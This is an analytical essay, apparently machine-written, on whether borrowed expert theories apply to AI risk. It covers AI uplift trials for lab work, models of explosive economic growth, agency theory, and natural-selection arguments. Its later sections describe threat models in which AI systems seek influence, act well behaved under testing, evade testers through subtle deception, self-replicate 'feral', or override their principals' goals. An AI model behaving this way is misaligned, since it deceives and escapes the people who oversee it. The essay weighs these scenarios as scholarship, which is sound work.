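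Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described a 4.7-fold increase in the odds of writing a workable plan as making success almost five times more likely, but the probability of success rises by less than the odds do. If 20 percent of the internet group had written a workable plan (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 percent of the AI group, which is 2.7 times the share.

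Transformer also quotes the institute as finding in internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to AI, and the institute said it hoped to release more of its laboratory results later. This finding does not necessarily conflict with Active Site's result, because some novices succeed without AI. Five of the nine people who succeeded at all the core tasks in Active Site's trial had none. Measuring uplift therefore requires knowing how many would have succeeded without help. The Los Alamos pilot did have a comparison group, but with about ten participants it was too small to settle anything. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

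### Trained people and newer models

Some critics of the trial think it studied the wrong people. They argue that a trained biologist knows what to ask a chatbot and can recognise a bad answer, so AI should become useful to biologists before beginners can benefit from it. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators concluded that a government scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters. On this view, AI will have been helping more dangerous people for years by the time it visibly helps novices.

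Others reply that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. For the biologists to pose the greater danger overall, each would have to be more than 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed. That is possible if a novice's chance is close to zero, as the trial suggests it may be for a complete project. The calculation also assumes that murderous intent is equally common in both groups, and nobody knows whether it is.

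The critics are right that evidence about novices cannot settle the matter. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on dangerous planning exercises with its model and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial of trained people, and the closest evidence comes from ordinary research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, says trials with experts will be substantially harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

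Newer models could also change the result for novices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled poorly written questions better. But nobody appears to have repeated the trial with these models. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models during it. The METR author would like a new trial about every six months.

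The forecasters had expected too much of AI in the laboratory. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues had shown how much of the failure came from bad advice. AI companies can probably fix bad advice faster than novices can improve their manual skills.

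## Economists and the prediction of explosive growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, doubling roughly every 35 years. Some people in AI safety think that AI able to replace workers could make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, which would double output in less than three years. Writers on the subject call this explosive growth.

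Davidson (2021) wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about AI risk. The funder was trying to forecast when AI would transform the world, and wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to think this would not happen by 2100. Davidson found none. Ordinary growth models tend to predict explosive growth if machines can do people's jobs.

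### Workers that can be built

A simple model of an economy is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3,

where Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on) and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles its capital but not its workers, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or only 23 percent, because there is nobody to run many of the new machines. If it doubles both, output doubles. At present a country can invest in more machines but can't manufacture more people, so investment alone brings smaller and smaller gains.

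If AI systems could do any worker's job, investment could increase L as well as K. Growth would then depend on how much an artificial worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate that the economy would grow by more than 30 percent a year, even with no improvement in technology, if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people invest. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price s has to be about 20 percent, which is a normal rate for a Western country.

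The estimate of how much computing it takes to match a brain is very uncertain. If it takes ten times as much, people would have to invest everything they produce, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at 2023 prices. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots and the chance that huge demand would make chips more expensive.

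Research could make growth accelerate further, because every factory can use the same idea at once, unlike a machine. Ideas are getting harder to find, and one estimate for the United States implies that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by only about 25 percent (a factor of 2^0.32). But if AI workers also do the research, and an economy doubles its machines, AI workers and research effort, output rises to 2.5 times its earlier level (2 × 1.25). The economy can then invest more than twice as much, so the next doubling takes less time, and growth keeps speeding up until something runs short.

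Some inputs, such as land, cannot be doubled, so doubling everything else may not quite double output. Let β be the exponent on all the inputs that people can build. Growth still accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, which means β must be above about 0.68.

Davidson thinks a similar feedback loop drove growth for most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as they got richer. Growth stopped accelerating because this broke the feedback loop, which AI workers could restore.

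The historical evidence for this is suggestive. Davidson cites a study of five regions that had long been isolated from one another. The regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. But ancient figures are highly uncertain, and most papers on the subject attribute the acceleration to a single transformation around the Industrial Revolution.

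Davidson gives explosive growth a probability of more than one in three if robots can do any human job more cheaply than a person. Erdil and Besiroglu think the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about even.

### Weak links

The main objection from economists is that production needs many different tasks, and the ones that AI can't do will hold back the rest. How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. With two equally important tasks and a σ of 0.5, output is

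Y = 2 ÷ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂),

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task. If both start at 1, output is 1. Now suppose AI takes over the first task. Raising X₁ to 10 raises output to 1.82, and raising it to 100 gives 1.98. Even an unlimited amount of the first task only doubles output.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people would not stay in the jobs AI had taken over. If everyone who did the first task moves to the second, X₂ rises to 2 and the limit on output rises to 4. The difference is much larger when AI can do most tasks:

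| Share of tasks AI cannot do | Largest rise in output if workers stay put | Largest rise if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

A hundredfold rise would mean growth of about 31 percent a year if it took 17 years, but less than 10 percent if it took 50. These limits also assume that AI does an unlimited amount of every task it can do, and that workers can learn the remaining tasks.

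Predictions about explosive growth depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for substitution between tasks. They argue that the usual estimates are too high for this purpose because those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks. With a σ of 0.3, automating all but a tenth of tasks multiplies output by at most 27, or by only 2.7 if workers don't move to the remaining tasks.

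Computers are the best evidence for weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti found that productivity in the US computer industry grew by 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, compared with 1.2 percent for private business as a whole since 1950. Since 2000, the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent because their price fell faster than their use grew.

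This shows what happens when machines become extremely good at some tasks while people still do the rest, but not what would happen if machines could do them all.

### Economists who model full automation

Economists as a profession have not ruled out explosive growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues mention a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones calls faster growth "distinctly possible" if machines can do everything people can.

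Jones and Tonetti's model includes feedback between automation and research. When they assume that AI continues the past pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop applying before then, but it still allows explosive growth. The explosion comes late because it can't begin until the last weak links disappear.

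In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) explains why this model is unlikely to persuade people who expect rapid growth. The model treats all innovation alike, whereas companies would have strong reasons to work on whichever tasks were holding them back. It also has no separate category for AI workers and no way for AI research to speed up AI in particular. Coey admits that listing such omissions is much easier than building a better model.

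These are reasonable criticisms, and correcting most of the omissions would probably make growth faster. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about timing. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, while the blogger, who expects automation to come sooner, predicts at least 30 percent by then. Economists know more than most people about how a shortage of one input limits production, but predicting when software and robots will be able to do the remaining tasks mostly requires knowledge of AI.

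### Slow adoption and steady growth

Economists also point out that useful technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to have much effect on productivity. Businesses have to reorganise, and power stations and data centres take years to build.

American growth stayed near 2 percent through all these changes. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened. So automation may already have been the main source of growth for decades without accelerating it. The 87 percent figure is rough because they used ChatGPT to estimate when firms automated each task.

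The steady trend is a good reason to doubt that any important invention will make growth explode. It is weaker evidence about AI that could replace nearly all workers, because no earlier invention did that. Davidson also notes that people in the past would have been wrong to rule out growth rates nobody had yet seen. But in 2021 Davidson found no sign of explosive growth in the economic data, and took this as a reason to doubt that it would arrive within 20 years.

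In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, a widely cited estimate that is much lower than any of these scenarios. According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu thought that most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value, or that AI could not yet do them reliably. Aghion and Simon Bunel made different assumptions and got about 0.7 points. Acemoglu's estimate is about the economic effects of the AI of 2024, so it provides little evidence about machines that can do every job.

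### What economists forecast in 2026

Karger and colleagues asked economists what would follow if AI became far more capable. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast what would happen under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. These are the median forecasts of annual US growth in the late 2040s:

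| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' forecasts imply that an extra percentage point of growth under rapid progress would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. But growth of 3.5 percent has happened before, and even the top of the AI experts' range is less than a third of the threshold for explosive growth.

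The sample may not represent the whole profession. The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts. Only 147 finished the survey, and the researchers then removed some who did not meet their criteria. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little, but it could not correct for every difference between participants and those who declined.

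### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance in economists' forecasts of growth for 2030. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1 percent came from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about which scenario was likely.

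The second figure is so small partly because economists expected the scenarios to have similar effects. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Moving those 13 points of probability from the moderate scenario to the rapid one adds less than 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. If they had expected 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the same change would have added more than 3 points, and disagreement about how likely rapid progress is would have mattered a lot.

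Experts in this survey disagreed mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. That is encouraging for deferring to economists, because economic effects are closer to their subject. But some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI, since two people could read the same description and picture different machines. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, though when respondents departed from the rapid scenario, they most often assumed that robots would improve more slowly than software.

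### Did the economists consider the premise?

Earlier surveys were a poor guide to what economists thought about advanced AI. In one that Davidson describes, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year until 2100. The organisers had shown them twentieth-century growth rates but told them nothing about advanced AI or the longer history of accelerating growth, so their agreement is weak evidence about growth in an economy with artificial workers.

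The 2026 survey has much better coverage, because economists had to assume the AI capabilities before forecasting growth. It is harder to tell whether they worked out the consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the reasons they gave for their forecasts. Many cited slow adoption, or shortages of energy and chips, which are real answers to the argument for explosive growth. Some cited an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars. An ageing population is a good reason to expect slow growth if people still do most of the work, but a poor one if machines can replace the missing workers. Others simply extended the past trend, saying that no developed economy had ever kept up double-digit growth.

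Slow adoption also explains economists' forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. By 2050 in the rapid scenario, businesses would have had about 20 years to adopt the technology, and economists expected people to use generative AI in 62 percent of their working hours. They still expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work. They seem to have pictured AI mostly as a tool for workers, even though the scenario described machines better than people at most tasks. The survey also prominently displayed past growth figures, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to them.

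A forecast of 3.5 percent could still be right. In the rapid scenario, AI could do "most" tasks, and in a model with weak links the remaining tasks can hold growth down for a long time. Economists' scepticism therefore deserves considerable weight when AI can do most jobs but not all. It deserves much less when AI can do every job, because the survey didn't cover that case and the few economists who have modelled it often find that growth could explode.

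### Byrnes's complaint about economists

In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that training in economics makes it harder to think clearly about AI that could start and run companies, do research and learn new skills as an ambitious adult can.

He first objects that economists call machines "capital", which suggests tools that people own and operate, while the AI he has in mind would behave more like labour. He also objects to the assumption that markets settle into equilibrium. When the number of workers grows, they find new things to do, so their labour does not become worthless, and when production of a manufactured good grows, it usually gets cheaper to make. AI workers would have both properties, so building more of them would make each one cheaper and encourage people to build still more, with no obvious stopping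 point.

Growth economics can handle both of these points. Davidson's models treat AI as capital and still produce explosive growth when AI can replace labour. One commenter on the post replied that a market can be in equilibrium at every moment while prices and quantities keep changing. In Jones and Tonetti's model, markets are in equilibrium and incomes can still become infinite. The same commenter thought chips and electricity would limit how fast AI workers could multiply. Byrnes expected the AI workers to design around any shortage, but the commenter replied that redesigning a whole industry takes time and is limited by the slowest step.

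Byrnes's claim about economists' intuitions is better supported. An economics professor replied that colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool people use. Another economist agreed that the profession had been slow to see what AI might do. Byrnes also complained that Acemoglu, in his 2024 estimate, assumed without clearly stating it that AI techniques would not advance far beyond those of the day.

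Other commenters thought the post was unfair because doubts about superintelligence are common throughout universities, and a growing number of economists study AI that could transform the economy. Byrnes conceded that economists were no more to blame than computer scientists or neuroscientists, and that the tone was too mocking. He said his main target was economists who had never considered such AI possible. That description doesn't fit the economists in the 2026 survey very well, since they gave a 14 percent chance that AI would surpass people at most tasks within about five years. An account of why economists might be mistaken is mainly a reason to check what kind of AI an economist has in mind before relying on a forecast, and isn't evidence that economists are mistaken.

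Two of the complaints are about what growth figures leave out. Byrnes points out that something AI makes very cheap may add little to measured output, however much it changes people's lives. One commenter answered that a transformation of many industries would still show up in the figures. Byrnes also thinks economists focus too much on trade that benefits both sides, when a powerful AI might do better by using force. Growth models don't address that possibility, so a forecast of slow growth doesn't imply that AI will be safe.

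Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion in the working-paper version of the essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). He argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because strengthening most of a chain does little good while one link is weak. They may also bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can do great harm. A criminal with an AI system that is very good at hacking could damage the financial system long before AI had automated the rest of the economy.

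### What growth figures can show so far

The evidence that Karger and colleagues reviewed in early 2026 was mixed. One American study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. A Danish study found similar declines, but they were not strongly linked to whether firms used AI. Wages in the most exposed American industries had not fallen. The US economy had grown by about 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and productivity by about 1 percent.

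AI's effect on research matters more for the feedback argument than its effect on today's jobs does. In March 2026 Coey thought AI was becoming roughly equivalent to a digital worker in software engineering, and reported more and more anecdotes of it helping scientists. But research also has weak links. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Faster coding will speed up discovery only modestly if choosing questions or running experiments takes most of the time.

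Ordinary growth so far doesn't refute the prediction of explosive growth, because by the argument's own arithmetic, most of the growth comes near the end of automation. Suppose the model has a σ of 0.5 and workers move to the remaining tasks. If AI takes over the first tenth of all tasks in a decade, output rises by at most 23 percent, or about 2 percent a year. If AI later takes a decade to cut the share of tasks it can't do from 20 to 10 percent, output can quadruple, growing about 15 percent a year.

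## Agency theory and natural selection: do the borrowed theories apply to AI?

Critics have used agency theory, as well as growth theory, against AI safety. The economist Robin Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky about whether a single AI system could take over the world in a weekend, objecting that innovation nearly always comes in small steps spread over many industries. In 2019 he criticised a slower scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which he thought ignored relevant work in agency theory. A few years later, two philosophers argued that a paper applying evolutionary biology to AI had applied the theory too broadly.

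### What an agent costs

Agency theory studies how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act on its behalf when the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does.

Take an invented case in which an owner hires a manager for a project that earns $100,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80 percent of the time if the manager works hard and 40 percent of the time otherwise. The manager finds hard work unpleasant enough to want $10,000 for it. An owner who could watch the manager would pay exactly that. But this owner sees only the result, and the manager has no savings to pay a fine. The owner therefore has to offer a bonus b for success, large enough that hard work pays:

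0.8b − 10,000 ≥ 0.4b.

The smallest such bonus is $25,000. A manager who works hard receives 80 percent of that on average, or $20,000, for work worth $10,000. The other $10,000 is an agency rent, which is what an agent earns beyond the cost of the work because the principal can't monitor it perfectly. If an idle manager succeeded half the time, the result would be weaker evidence of effort, and the rent would rise to about $16,700.

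The owner expects to keep $60,000 even after paying the $10,000 rent, compared with $40,000 from an unpaid manager who doesn't try. In models like this, a rational principal never loses by delegating, because a principal who foresaw a loss would not hire the agent.

### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's objection

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, expects AI to help people more with goals they can measure than with goals they care about. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, for example, because trial and error soon shows what brings the number down. Companies, police forces and governments would use AI to pursue measurable goals like this. For a while people could fix the measures that went wrong, but eventually the system would become too complicated to correct. People would be getting richer, so they might not agree that anything was wrong.

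Christiano also fears that training will produce AI systems that try to expand their own influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well, so a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well. If developers test for good behaviour, it also has a reason to appear well behaved. These systems might be useful and seem harmless until a war or a cyberattack gave them the chance to take control permanently.

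In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) interpreted this as a prediction of enormous agency failure. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and coordination among agents, but they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Most of their models assume that agents reason perfectly, and the rents those agents extract are usually modest. Hanson expected losses to AI agents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of their work. He also doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with cleverer advisers. Because the literature is so large, with 234,000 papers listed on Google Scholar under the keyword "principal-agent", Hanson thought anyone who considered AI a radical exception should have to explain why.

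Christiano replied that the models assume a perfectly rational principal as well. He argued that a principal who can't follow the agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks the agent's information, and economists already know that hidden information causes agency problems. He also extended Hanson's example. If a neighbouring king gets much cleverer advisers, the child must rely more and more on their own advisers to keep up, and gradually loses control to them. Hanson answered that only some kinds of hidden information cause trouble, such as information about the agent's ability and effort. He said a few models already had imperfectly rational principals and did not show huge extra rents, and asked for one that did.

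But Christiano thought ordinary rents, not unusually large ones, would gradually make AI systems rich and influential as a group. He expected people to be wealthier than without AI unless a conflict broke out, but to have a smaller share of influence over the future. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms as long as the two countries don't fight.

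Hanson's interpretation was understandable, since the original essay described people getting what they measured instead of what they wanted. Given the clarification, his objection doesn't address Christiano's main claim. But the clarification also means that agency theory can't establish that claim, so Christiano needs separate reasons to think that AI systems would keep what they gained and use it against people.

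### What the economists had and had not modelled

Carlier and Davidson searched the principal-agent literature and consulted economists for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They concluded that the literature provides little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario, or the older one in which a single superintelligent system takes its designers by surprise. Agency theory can help estimate how much an agent will earn, but not what the agent will do with the money. For example, if an employee uses their wages to buy a gun and shoots the employer, the employer's loss is not an agency rent.

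The surprise scenario depends on the AI system doing something harmful that its designers had not thought of. Nearly all agency models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action available to the agent. Suppose this assumption fails in the invented case, and the manager can fake a success without any effort, in a way the owner never considered. Faking it later costs the owner $1 million but earns the manager the full $25,000 bonus, while honest work leaves the manager only $10,000 better off. The bonus therefore gives the manager an incentive to cause the loss.

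The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that this kind of conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions, which may be why economists have paid it little attention. He warned against taking the literature to mean that such disasters cannot happen. A model also cannot predict whether the designers of a real AI system will overlook something, because the modeller has to assume beforehand whether they will.

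Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Takuro Yamashita, another economist they consulted, said this was because economists more often study a sophisticated company that exploits an individual's mistakes. Hanson's 234,000 papers therefore contain very little about principals who can't keep up with their agents. A LessWrong moderator pointed out in the comments on *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that Carlier and Davidson had not described how they searched, so there may be more than two such papers.

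Most models also assume that courts will enforce contracts. Armstrong objected to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so institutions have to be strong enough to punish them. Carlier and Davidson thought enforcement was a reasonable assumption while AI systems were about as capable as people, or if other AI systems did the enforcing. They added that people would stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to a contract. A commenter doubted this, because people might accept small losses for large benefits until a catastrophe came. The commenter seems right, since Christiano's scenario involves that kind of slow, profitable loss of control.

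The results of agency models also depend heavily on their details. AI systems may be harder to monitor than people, which would raise their rents, but they are also easy to copy, and competition between copies would lower those rents. Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents would inevitably earn some rent. They withdrew this claim after Wei Dai, a commenter, pointed to a textbook model in which agents earn none. The rent in the invented case would also disappear if several managers had savings and could bid for the job, because they would pay up to $10,000 to get it.

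Hanson was unimpressed by the review, saying he had only claimed that the burden of argument lay with people who thought AI was different, and that critics could attack any theory for its unproven assumptions. He also argued that real employers are often unaware of what their employees might do, so if this mattered much, models that ignored it should already have failed. Carlier and Davidson replied that a sudden, massive gap in intelligence could cause unawareness on a different scale, though they accepted that the lack of precedent counted somewhat against the surprise scenario.

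Hanson's complaint would be fair if Carlier and Davidson had merely said that economists' assumptions might be wrong, but they identified particular assumptions and explained why AI might violate them. This keeps the literature from counting heavily against either scenario, but it doesn't make either one likely. If economists have rarely modelled weak principals because their usual questions didn't call for it, they would have been equally silent whether smarter agents were dangerous or harmless, so their silence is little or no evidence either way (in the terms Goldman uses for expert testimony, its likelihood ratio is about 1).

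Other scholars have found agency theory useful for describing the problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the goals people give an AI system to a contract that can't cover every situation. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on both the economic theory and the law of agency. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined much of what AI researchers call scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals.

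Experiments could provide the evidence that the older literature lacks. In 2023, Phelps and Ranson tested agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a simple online shopping task and found that both sometimes overrode the goals of the person they worked for. GPT-3.5 responded more to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. Results from two models can't show whether agency problems get worse as AI improves, and much more capable models have appeared since. But repeating the test across many generations of AI would address Hanson's question directly.

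### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition could shape AI systems more than their designers' good intentions do. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ from one another, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some must spread faster than others. The conditions don't require genes or living things, and AI systems seem to meet them. Companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

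Hendrycks then argues that selection will usually favour selfish systems. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps its own information to spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An AI system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to win more business. A system that a company can't easily do without will also outlast one that is simple to switch off. Careful developers can't prevent this alone, because their rivals may build the more selfish versions. Hendrycks thinks competition has already eroded safety, because developers replaced programs whose rules people could inspect with more capable systems that nobody fully understands.

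He also cites the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait. If copies resemble their originals perfectly, the average level of the trait changes in each generation by

Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄,

where z is an individual's level of the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer.

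Suppose 1 percent of AI systems are ruthless, and companies copy them 10 percent more often than careful ones. Ruthless systems will be in the majority after 49 generations. If customers and regulators instead cause companies to copy them 10 percent less often, only about one system in 17,000 will be ruthless by then. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so although they guarantee that selection will happen, they don't determine which traits it will favour.

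### Wild animals or domestic ones?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this gap. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders refused to breed from aggressive dogs. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems fit that definition because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. AI systems now write much of the code at leading companies, but people still decide which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of defining natural selection broadly enough to include breeding and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

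Hendrycks had partly anticipated this in an appendix, where he wrote that competition limits what developers can choose, so their choices are a form of natural selection. He also quoted the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says the difference between artificial and natural selection has no theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about biology but say the difference matters a great deal for predicting whether AI systems will be selfish. They are right, because a breeder can reverse the sign of the covariance.

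Hendrycks can still argue that competition will make AI developers breed for dangerous traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed, because customers and regulators demanded safety. But customers may put less pressure on AI companies. Airline passengers risk their own lives and find out when planes crash, whereas an AI system may harm people who never bought it, and a deceptive one may hide its faults from those who did. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulators will find AI harder to control because it has so many uses and its workings are obscure. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill. And they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they went "feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

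Their reply refutes the step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness, but it only narrows the larger argument, which now depends on which traits companies, armies and customers will reward and whether they can tell which traits a system has. Answering those questions takes knowledge of markets, regulation and AI more than of evolution.

### The biologists' answer

In April 2026, two biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI that can evolve. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises their distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, so the biologists agree with the philosophers on the theory. But they think AI may be moving towards an ecosystem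 scenario.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections. They say farmers selected animals and crops for traits such as fur colour and size, which did not affect the farmers' control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might affect how well they can control them. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without getting harder to control. The three also point out that many people can copy and modify openly available models, and some will select for hacking ability or for evading filters. Boudry replies that thousands of uncoordinated farmers domesticated crops too, and that a criminal who builds a malicious AI system is still breeding it for a human purpose.

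The chess comparison is weak because the worry is about systems that understand how people select them. Boudry's own earlier paper with Friederich describes a chess program as having a narrow goal and no conception of what it is or how people trained it. The point about criminals is correct, but it offers little reassurance about the harm they do.

The biologists' best objection is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this for feral AI, but something similar could happen during ordinary testing. For example, a company might train systems of which 9 percent are obviously deceptive and 1 percent are subtly deceptive. If its testers reject 90 percent of the obvious cases but only 20 percent of the subtle ones, deceptive systems fall from 10 percent of the total to about 2 percent, which fits Boudry's view that companies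 select against deception. But the subtle cases rise from a tenth of the deceptive systems to nearly half.

The two sides are closer on policy than on the size of the danger. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three scientists want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry would probably ban self-replicating AI agents as well. He expects some to escape eventually, but thinks defenders could contain them roughly as they contain computer viruses. He also replied in the journal that had published the paper, in July 2026, as the blog prior probability notes in *Is evolvable AI a threat?*

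### What a specialist can settle

A specialist who objects to an argument about AI may mean that the argument misstates a theory, that the theory doesn't apply to AI, or that the conclusion is false. The specialist has much more authority on some of these points than on others.

Outsiders should defer almost completely to a field's experts about what its theories imply. Whether Lewontin's conditions imply selfishness is a question within evolutionary theory, and both the philosophers and the biologists in this dispute think it is crucial who controls reproduction. Mistakes about what a theory implies are also the easiest for an outsider to check, as Wei Dai did with a textbook model.

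Judging whether a theory applies to AI requires knowledge of both the theory and AI. An economist knows which assumptions a result depends on, including some that outsiders often miss, but has no special knowledge of whether future AI systems will find actions that their designers overlooked. Most of Hanson's objection and of the domestication argument is about whether a theory applies, so each deserves only partial deference. Conditional statements deserve more. Garrett could say with full authority what happens in a model if the principal is unaware of a harmful action, because this required no opinion about AI.

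Specialists have the least authority when they say that an argument's conclusion is false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside the argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Someone who fears AI for that reason can accept everything they say about evolution and be just as worried. A reader persuaded only by Hendrycks should go back to roughly the probability they gave his conclusion before reading him, which need not be zero. Hanson was careful to say only that Christiano had not made the case, not that the scenario was impossible. Boudry goes further and predicts that feral AI would not mean the end of the world. He may be right, but that depends on how well defenders would do against such systems, which is not a question about evolutionary theory.

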